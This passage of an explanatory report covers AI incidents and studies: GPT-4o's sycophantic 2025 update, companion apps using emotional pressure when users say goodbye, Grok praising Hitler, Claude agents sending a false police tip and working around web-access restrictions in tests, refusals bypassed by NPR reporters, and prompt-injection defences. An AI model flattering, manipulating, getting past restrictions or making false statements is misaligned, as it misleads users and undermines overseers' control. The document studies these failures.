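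These models behave as if they had a rule with a condition that nobody wrote and that a tester has to guess. Even an instruction forbidding the behaviour may trigger it. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary ones. During training they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", hoping to keep the persona from spreading. Without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the original instruction they nearly always did, and when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters" they still did in a substantial share of replies.

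Further training on good examples helps. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of prompts that resembled the code examples, though this was about ten times their rate on the standard questions. ChatGPT has so many users that misaligned answers could still reach many people at that rate.

### Finding the next one before release

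Both discoveries came after training. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident, according to Li and colleagues. OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's mentions of goblins in November 2025 and retired the personality that produced many of them four months later, when the next model was already in training.

Earlier warnings may be possible. Wang and colleagues sometimes saw the toxic persona pattern strengthen before their tests detected any misaligned answers. Li and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, could partly predict from the model's state before fine-tuning which questions it would later answer badly. These methods work best when developers already suspect the training data and know what kind of behaviour to measure, and nobody at OpenAI had reason to suspect that rewarding playfulness would make the model mention pigeons.

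The goblins were also unusually easy to spot. An essay of May 2026 on the forum LessWrong, *the goblins are the paperclips*, argues that OpenAI caught the habit only because it involved one noun that anyone could search for. A reward could just as easily change how confident a model sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question, and no word search would find that. This argument is sound, since a chatbot that became slightly more likely to recommend expensive shoes would be much harder to notice than one that mentioned goblins. The essay also guesses that such spreading is much more common than the known cases suggest, but nobody has counted.

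Developers sometimes cannot trace a model's behaviour to its cause. When Anthropic assessed the behaviour of its Claude models in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, it could not identify a single root cause. Its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and it has since added tests for the behaviours it found.

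## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their anger. A reward signal had helped to cause this behavior. Researchers call it sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### Five days in April

OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million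 people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation OpenAI published on April 29.

One user complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test by someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". The scripted chatbot Tessa had once praised a user who planned not to eat, but it sent the same sentence whatever the user had typed, while GPT-4o wrote its praise to fit the request.

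### Why the checks missed it

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away.

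The results of OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behaviour mostly looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, even though the company's written principles for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. In a trial, a small number of ordinary users seemed to like the new model. But the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on these measures.

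The only warning came from expert testers who chatted with the model before its release. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial had gone well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

### How approval can outweigh accuracy

Suppose a customer of the shoe shop asks, "I bought these 45 days ago, so I can still get a refund, right?" The limit is 30 days. During training, a model writes two replies to this question. The correct one explains that the refund period is over, and the agreeable one says yes.

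Two reward signals score the replies out of 10. The quality signal gives the correct reply 9 and the agreeable one 3. The approval signal, based on users' ratings, gives them 5 and 9, because people often click thumbs-up before they find out that an answer is wrong. If $w$ is the weight on approval, the total score is

$$(1-w) \times \text{quality} + w \times \text{approval}$$

| Weight on approval | Correct reply | Agreeable reply |
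|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 70% | 6.2 | 7.2 |

Training makes the wrong reply more likely when the weight is above 60%. Suppose the weight starts at 30% and two teams each propose a change that raises it by 20 points. Either change alone brings the weight to 50%, so training still makes the correct reply more likely. Both together bring it to 70%, which is above the threshold. OpenAI uses many more signals than this example and did not publish their weights, but its account describes the same kind of failure.

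The threshold depends on the question. If the honest reply leads by $q$ points on quality and the agreeable one leads by $a$ points on approval, the agreeable one wins when

$$w > \frac{q}{q+a}$$

For the refund question, $q$ is 6 and $a$ is 4. If the user asks instead whether they were right to shout at their sister, there is no policy to check, and the honest reply might lead by only 1 point on quality. The threshold then drops to 20%. A model could therefore flatter people about their private lives while answering factual questions correctly, and a test of factual questions would miss the flattery.

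### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when trial results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testers and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's report on this "AI personality bug" to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

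Outsiders can see that OpenAI kept some of these promises. When it updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it published results from a new test for unhealthy emotional dependence. But a test for sycophancy would not have caught the goblins, and OpenAI's promise to offer users a choice of personalities may have contributed to them, because one of the personalities it later offered was Nerdy.

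### How common sycophancy is

ChatGPT and its competitors were already flattering people before the April update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports tests of 11 models for approval of the user's actions. A model can approve of these actions while disagreeing with what the user wrote, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you". According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the flattering update.

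On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was about 48 percentage points higher. These percentages exclude answers that took no clear side, which made up more than two thirds of a typical model's answers. The models still endorsed users far more often than people did when the researchers counted those answers in other ways. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

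The most quoted result comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This test is weaker than it looks, because random answers would side with the poster about as often. The individual answers are more informative. The Decoder quotes one about a person who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

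### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who got the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

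In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, read a reply, and then wrote to the other person involved. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Whether they believed the reply came from a person or an AI made no difference.

These experiments compare approval with disapproval, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, not from flattery making them less so. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so they do not show whether anyone failed to make up with a friend.

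People still trusted the flattering version more, rated its answers as better, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences.

### Warmth without agreement

Many people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot want sympathy more than a verdict, and much agreement is harmless. Cheng and colleagues concede that endorsing someone's everyday plans may do no harm. They also accept, in a reply to Meng titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right amount of agreement depends on whether a user wants an adviser, an editor or an assistant. They compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, and they leave open whether close friends would take the user's side more often or be franker because they have to live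 with the result.

But a chatbot can be warm without agreeing. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people the same advice in either a friendly or a machine-like style. Whether the advice sided with them affected how far people thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, but the style affected neither. So a company could keep the friendly tone and drop the automatic approval. Training a model to be warm is riskier than rewriting its replies in a warm style, since the warm-sounding models described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* made more factual errors.

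People may also enjoy agreement more than they benefit from it. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in October 2026, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People liked the chatbot more and were keener to use it again when it agreed with them, but they felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages when it challenged them. A popular chatbot with its normal settings had about the same effects as the agreeable one.

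### Where newer models stand

Developers have since reported large improvements. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, from late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging delusions, according to notes by wphillipmoore (2026) on a post by the company. In June 2026 Anthropic reported another marked improvement in Claude Sonnet 5, but the new model was also slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

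OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets a rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. In difficult conversations with under-18s, GPT-6 Astra handled emotional reliance better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Progress has been uneven. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt asked it to state something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. It is then agreeing with the company that deploys it, which matters when that company is selling something.

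All these figures come from the developers' own tests, so they can't be compared with Cheng and colleagues' results to show how much the problem has shrunk. Simple instructions can also help. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling a model not to just agree cut the number of replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with an AI character. Most earn more from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps reply when a user says goodbye.

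Researchers tested six popular companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read every reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this.

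To test whether the pressure works, the researchers built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a farewell, received one of six replies and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the averages.

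| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
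| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Hinting at something left unsaid was the most effective tactic, and it did not make people more likely to want to quit the app, so companies have little commercial reason to drop it. Clinging and threatening replies also kept people longer, but they made people want to leave the app for good.

The defence that people are getting what they want is weaker here than for flattery, because enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity kept them talking after the unfinished remark, and anger led them to write more after the other replies. About three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed polite, including one who offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

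The measured effect is small, averaging less than a minute and a half of extra time. But the participants were paid to talk to a companion they had just met, and the study did not test teenagers or follow lonely or attached users over months.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether anyone designed these replies. When an older website labels its opt-out button "No, I like paying full price", somebody must have written those words. A companion's plea could come from a developer's instruction to keep users talking, from training that rewarded long conversations, or from clingy characters in fiction that the model learned from. On Character.ai, users write the characters, so they may have made them needy. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without such pleas, but it doesn't show what causes them in other apps. To find out, an investigator would need each app's system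 prompts, character descriptions and reward signals.

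## Grok in 2025 and Claude agents in 2026: instructions that did not work as rules

Even someone who had a companion app's full system prompt might not be able to tell which sentence made its characters cling to users. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had this problem in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public. It had all of Grok's instructions but had to run experiments to find the ones responsible.

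### Sixteen hours on X

Grok publicly replies to people who mention it on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The name comes from the video game Wolfenstein 3D. One user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with an account that had seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok chose Hitler and wrote, "He'd spot the pattern and handle it decisively every damn time," according to Maginative. Grok also described camps as an effective solution.

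xAI apologised on July 12. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI had updated some of the software that feeds into Grok, and the update unexpectedly brought back a set of outdated instructions about how to interpret users' posts. It ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, and then xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company later removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new system prompt.

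The original mistake was an ordinary software bug, which programmers can find by comparing two versions of a program. To learn which of the restored sentences had caused the harm, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove part of a system to see what changes. It blamed three lines: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, Grok mirrored the tone of posts even when they were extremist.

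This account probably leaves out part of the cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. On July 6, the day before the faulty update, TechCrunch's *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (2025) already described antisemitic stereotypes in Grok's replies, which the outdated lines cannot explain. xAI deleted the public line on July 8, the day it disabled the chatbot, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the two changes. The company published no figures from its ablations.

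xAI also called the problem "independent of the underlying language model". That is true in the sense that nobody had retrained the model. But none of the lines xAI blamed mentions Hitler, camps or a video game, so the model must have drawn those from its training or from users' posts. Czopek likewise concludes that both the instructions and the material behind Grok's answers probably played a role.

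### How two instructions combine on an extremist post

To make a rule-based bot reflect the tone of a post, a programmer would have to list the tones and write a reply for each. Someone would have to write a neo-Nazi reply before the bot could answer a neo-Nazi post in the same tone, and that person would presumably recognize the reply as neo-Nazi while writing it.

A language model doesn't need such a list. It computes its token scores from the instruction and the user's post together, so the same instruction has different effects on different posts. In extremist posts, "politically correct" often means anyone who objects to racism. Next to such a post, an instruction not to fear offending politically correct people makes the model more likely to agree with the post. The tone instruction makes it more likely to copy the post's vocabulary and attitude. Neither instruction mentions any ethnic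 group, and both look harmless next to a post about football.

Some invented numbers show how the two lines can add up. Suppose Grok has only two possible replies to a post, a hostile one and a civil one, and that the softmax formula chooses between them as if each were a single token. If the hostile reply's score is $d$ points above the civil one's, its probability at temperature 1 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

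Without the outdated lines, $d$ is −4 for an extremist post and −8 for a friendly post about football. The line about offending people raises $d$ by 1.5 for both. The tone line raises it by 3 for the extremist post but lowers it by 1 for the football post, because that post is friendly.

| Outdated lines in the prompt | Hostile reply to the football post | Hostile reply to the extremist post |
|---|---|---|
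| Neither | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| Offending people | 0.15% | 7.6% |
| Reflecting the tone | 0.01% | 26.9% |
| Both | 0.06% | 62.2% |

A tester who tried the tone line only on ordinary posts would conclude that it made Grok more civil. On the extremist post, the two lines raise the probability by 5.8 and 25.1 percentage points when used separately, but by 60.4 points together. Their effects on the score add up, but the combined effect on the probability exceeds the sum of the separate effects because a given rise in score changes the probability most when the two replies are nearly tied. Once a hostile reply is in the thread, Grok's next reply may reflect that tone too.

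In this example, xAI would have identified both lines by removing one line at a time, because taking either out of the full prompt makes hostile replies much rarer. The method fails when either of two lines is enough to produce the same effect, since removing one leaves the other in place. Testing a 20-line prompt this way takes only 20 removals, but the prompt contains 190 pairs of lines and more than a million possible combinations. Each version also has to be tested many times, because a short test can easily miss a rare reply.

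### A false tip about a murder

An agent's instructions can fail in a similar way when it works with web pages instead of posts. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the site's form and indicated it might have information about one of the cases.

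On a shoe shop's page, a natural example task would be to search for a pair in size 42, which is harmless. On a page built around a police tip form, the natural example is to send a tip, so the same instruction produces a false statement to the police. Whoever wrote the instruction could not check every page that a random selection might bring up.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the review that found most of the cases. The review started in July with cybersecurity tests in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic later widened it to other tests, including those that deliberately allowed access, and looked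 for severe incidents before minor ones. The police hadn't noticed the tip either. After learning of it, they found it labeled as spam in the website's records and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

Two days later, Anthropic published its findings in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which states that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents the company had reported in July and September. In their statement, the police reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved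 Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives.

Anthropic is right that this tip did no known harm, but that was mostly because a label on the police's website kept it from detectives, not because of Anthropic's own safeguards. A more convincing tip might have wasted days of detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person. It is hard to say how likely that is because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred.

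The report also describes a Claude model that submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before the last step. In several cases Claude got past restrictions on real websites and servers. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

Persistence doesn't seem to explain the false tip. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the police form or anything else blocked Claude. Anthropic is changing its training to make such misbehaviour less likely, but a model that has learned to stop at obstacles could still send a false tip through a form open to everyone. It would also have to learn that some forms must not be used for practice.

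Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, which is a good start, but cases that nobody has seen yet are a harder test than those the tools' makers already knew about.

### What a web script would have done

Developers also test websites with scripts, which are rule-based programs that operate a web page. A script for the shoe shop might open the shop's address, type "42" into the field named "size" and press the button named "Search". On the police page it would find no field named "size" and stop with an error message. It could send a tip only if someone had written the police website's address, the names of the form's fields and the words of the tip into the script.

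Claude composed a message that fitted the page, so a detective could mistake it for evidence. A crude program that typed "test" into every form it found would also have sent junk to the Philadelphia police, and spammers have run programs like that for decades. But a detective would hardly mistake "test" for evidence, and the program's author would know that it submitted every form.

That ability is also the reason to use an agent. If the shop renames its field from "size" to "EU shoe size", the script breaks until a programmer fixes it, while an agent will usually fill in the new field correctly. But when a company relies on an agent to handle forms nobody described to it, what the agent types into them won't have been specified in advance.

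### How well recent models follow instructions

Developers train their models to follow system prompts and prioritize them over users' messages. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which instructions from different sources conflicted. This made it much harder to get the model to disobey its system prompt. But the model learned this ranking from examples, so it has a strong tendency to follow the ranking but is not guaranteed to.

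Long lists of instructions make failures more likely. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Few companies write prompts that long, but if a model obeys each of 20 instructions 99% of the time, and its failures are independent, it obeys all 20 in only 82% of replies.

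Newer models follow simple rules much better than older ones. In Google's test of easy questions, GPT-6.2 Astra followed them almost perfectly, except when its reasoning was set to low. Those questions have clear right answers, but instructions about style or judgement are harder to test, and some of them work against a trained habit, as OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex did.

Grok reflected the tone of the posts, as it had been instructed to, so better obedience would not have prevented the incident. Musk complained at the time that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed its instructions in the test when it made up a task and carried it out. In both cases, the writer of the instruction had not foreseen where it would apply.

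A model can obey every written rule and still produce a result that the rules' author did not expect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) describes a test in which the model worked for an imaginary airline that allowed no changes to its cheapest tickets. The test's designers expected the model to refuse when a distressed customer needed a different flight. Instead, it upgraded the customer to a better class of ticket, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight. The test counted this as a failure. Anthropic considered the solution legitimate, and many customers would agree, but an airline that wanted to prevent all such changes might not.

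### Checks in ordinary code

When a condition must always hold, the usual remedy is to move it out of the prompt and into a rule-based program around the model. The shoe shop's chatbot can discuss refunds in any wording, while a separate program looks up the order date and blocks refunds after 30 days, however the customer phrases the request.

A similar check could have stopped the false tip. A program could let an agent submit forms on websites that a developer has listed, and hold any other submission for a person to approve. The developer wouldn't have to think of police websites in advance, because the hold would apply to every site not on the list.

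xAI could have used an even simpler check for Grok. Before each update went live, a program would have compared the system prompt, exactly as the model would receive it, with the last version someone had approved, and stopped the update if they differed. This would have caught the outdated lines without anyone having to predict their effect. It would not have caught the line about politically incorrect claims if xAI had approved it.

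Coded checks also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. The attack can work because the model receives both the user's request and the attacker's instructions as text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called CaMeL, which splits the work. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the latest invoice from the shoe shop to their accountant.

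1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, look up the accountant's address, send the email.
2. A second model reads the emails and picks out the information the program needs, but it can't take any actions.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks it against written policies before every action.

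A sentence hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never sees the invoice. With CaMeL, the system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. CaMeL works less well on tasks where the next step depends on the contents of a document. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

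CaMeL does not protect the wording of answers. A hidden sentence can still make the second model give the user a false summary of the invoice, even when every action is permitted. Similarly, the shop's program will block a refund on day 45, but the chatbot may already have promised one. To prevent that promise, the shop would have to check the reply as well, or send a prewritten message whenever a customer asks for a refund.

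Checking free text with written rules works badly. A filter that blocked every reply containing "Hitler" would have stopped some of Grok's posts, along with its answers to students' questions about the Second World War. It would also miss a politely worded antisemitic stereotype that didn't mention Hitler. A second language model can judge such sentences better, but its judgement also comes from learned probabilities, so it will miss some.

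Checks in code can also be wrong in the way Robodebt was, and then they are wrong in every case they cover. They enforce only what their programmers wrote. A program that blocked changes to the airline's cheapest tickets would have allowed Claude's solution, because the customer no longer had one of those tickets when Claude changed the flight. If the airline objected, a programmer could add a rule that blocks changes for a day after an upgrade. That rule would also stop a customer who had upgraded for another reason and fallen ill the next morning.

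## Chatbot answers about voting in the 2026 US elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, several groups tested chatbots on ordinary questions about voting, such as when to register and how to return a mail ballot. State laws and election offices determine the answers, so the testers could check each reply against an official source.

### Seven chatbots and the questions people type

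*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Dewey Digital, part of the Dewey Square Group, ran it for Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit that Gardner founded. The testers copied popular searches word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October they had 151,872 answers about 63 close races, covering candidates and likely winners as well as voting rules.

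In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics contained inaccurate or outdated information. In 5.9% of answers, the testers found errors that could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. More than half of the faulty answers therefore contained only errors that probably wouldn't have stopped anyone from voting.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were inaccurate or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample included equal numbers of answers from all seven chatbots, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*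 (2026), a summary of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. Anyone who relied on those dates could have registered too late.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected that the testers had reached Claude partly through its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The objection is reasonable because a chatbot's own app can add a system prompt, filters and election notices that the developer interface leaves out. The testers replied that Claude's answers from the interface and from its website were comparable, but they had checked this internally, so outsiders cannot verify it.

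Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI called "the experiment described" unrepresentative because it "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That criticism applies more to a separate test by NPR than to questions taken from autocomplete. NPR's reporters posed as New York voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five declined at first. The reporters got around most of the refusals by writing that they were in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave lists to both a liberal and a conservative voter. Grok wrote "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for" and supplied a list in its next answer. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". Training and system prompts alone can't guarantee that a chatbot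 will always follow such a rule.

### Ten states and two languages

A second study also found Claude less accurate than ChatGPT. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that works against extremism, tested six models in June 2026. For each of ten states, it used 15 ordinary questions, written after consulting current and former election officials, and 5 leading questions based on disputed or false claims. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 responses.

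Before grading, the researchers compiled full answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. A language model then flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts graded the responses by hand. In English, 71% of responses were accurate and complete. Another 16% had the main point right but were unclear or left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64%, which was close to the models from xAI, DeepSeek and Meta.

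This study also used developer interfaces for every model except Meta's, so it can't settle Anthropic's objection. But GPT-5.5 did well through the same kind of interface, which suggests the interface alone doesn't explain Claude's errors. Anthropic may still rely more than OpenAI does on safeguards in its app.

In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. Nearly two thirds of the drop in quality came from answers that were vague or left things out, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. When asked "Can I vote by mail?", the models gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. According to ISD, one of the researchers suggested that models have fewer Spanish sources to draw on. Some models may also have skipped the web search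 that the researchers had enabled. Only a third of answers that cited no source were complete, and less than a tenth of those in Spanish.

Gardner's testers also found that in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Old rules and neighbouring rules

Many of the wrong answers in the ISD study had been right a few years earlier. If the signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file, Arizona lets the voter confirm it after Election Day. The limit used to be five business days in elections that included a federal office. A temporary law changed it to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. In November 2026 the old rule would have given voters until Tuesday, November 10, but the real deadline was Sunday, November 8. Five of the six models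 gave the old rule in at least one language. A voter who followed it and called the election office on Monday would have been too late.

A language model is prone to repeating the old rule after such a change. Suppose 90 pages of its training text give five business days and 10 give five calendar days. A model that imitates the text well will give the old deadline about 90% of the time, and every time at temperature zero. Unlike the birthdays that DeepSeek invented, the old deadline appears in the training text and was correct when written. The two rules also differ by a single word, so the old one looks just as plausible.

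A web search helps only if it finds the current page. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for old pages and documents that are still online. No model got more than 70% of the Arizona questions right, which they attribute to a shortage of easy-to-find current information. In Ohio the best model scored 83% and the worst 30%, so differences between the models probably mattered more there.

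The chatbots often used dates from past elections. DeepSeek V4 Pro referred to 2024 election dates 15 times. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, which is a day late and matches the date of Election Day in 2025.

Different states also have similar voting rules. Chatbot answers repeatedly suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, although some states restrict this and may prosecute people who do it.

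Outdated answers vary in how much they can hurt voters. All six models warned, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot because the date on its envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled against that practice in 2025, but a voter who believed the warning would only take more care in dating the envelope. For Minnesota, models often wrote that the witness to an absentee ballot must be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter. Since 2024 any adult US citizen has been able to serve as the witness, so the outdated answer could discourage a student whose roommates all come from other states.

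Answers also left out rules that the models could provide when asked directly, so voters who didn't know to ask could miss them. Utah asks mail voters to write four identifying digits on their ballots, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. Ten of 12 answers to a direct question about the digits mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to other questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check.

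### Why the error rates run from 0% to 90%

Other tests produced very different figures. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries simple questions, such as the date of the general election. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, none of 402 answers did. However, the second round covered fewer states and used a different set of questions, and Google had started answering many election questions with only a list of links, which left less room for error. ChatGPT still wrote full answers and made no factual errors, but 88.9% of its lists of candidates for governor left out at least one candidate. States United counted these lists as incomplete rather than inaccurate.

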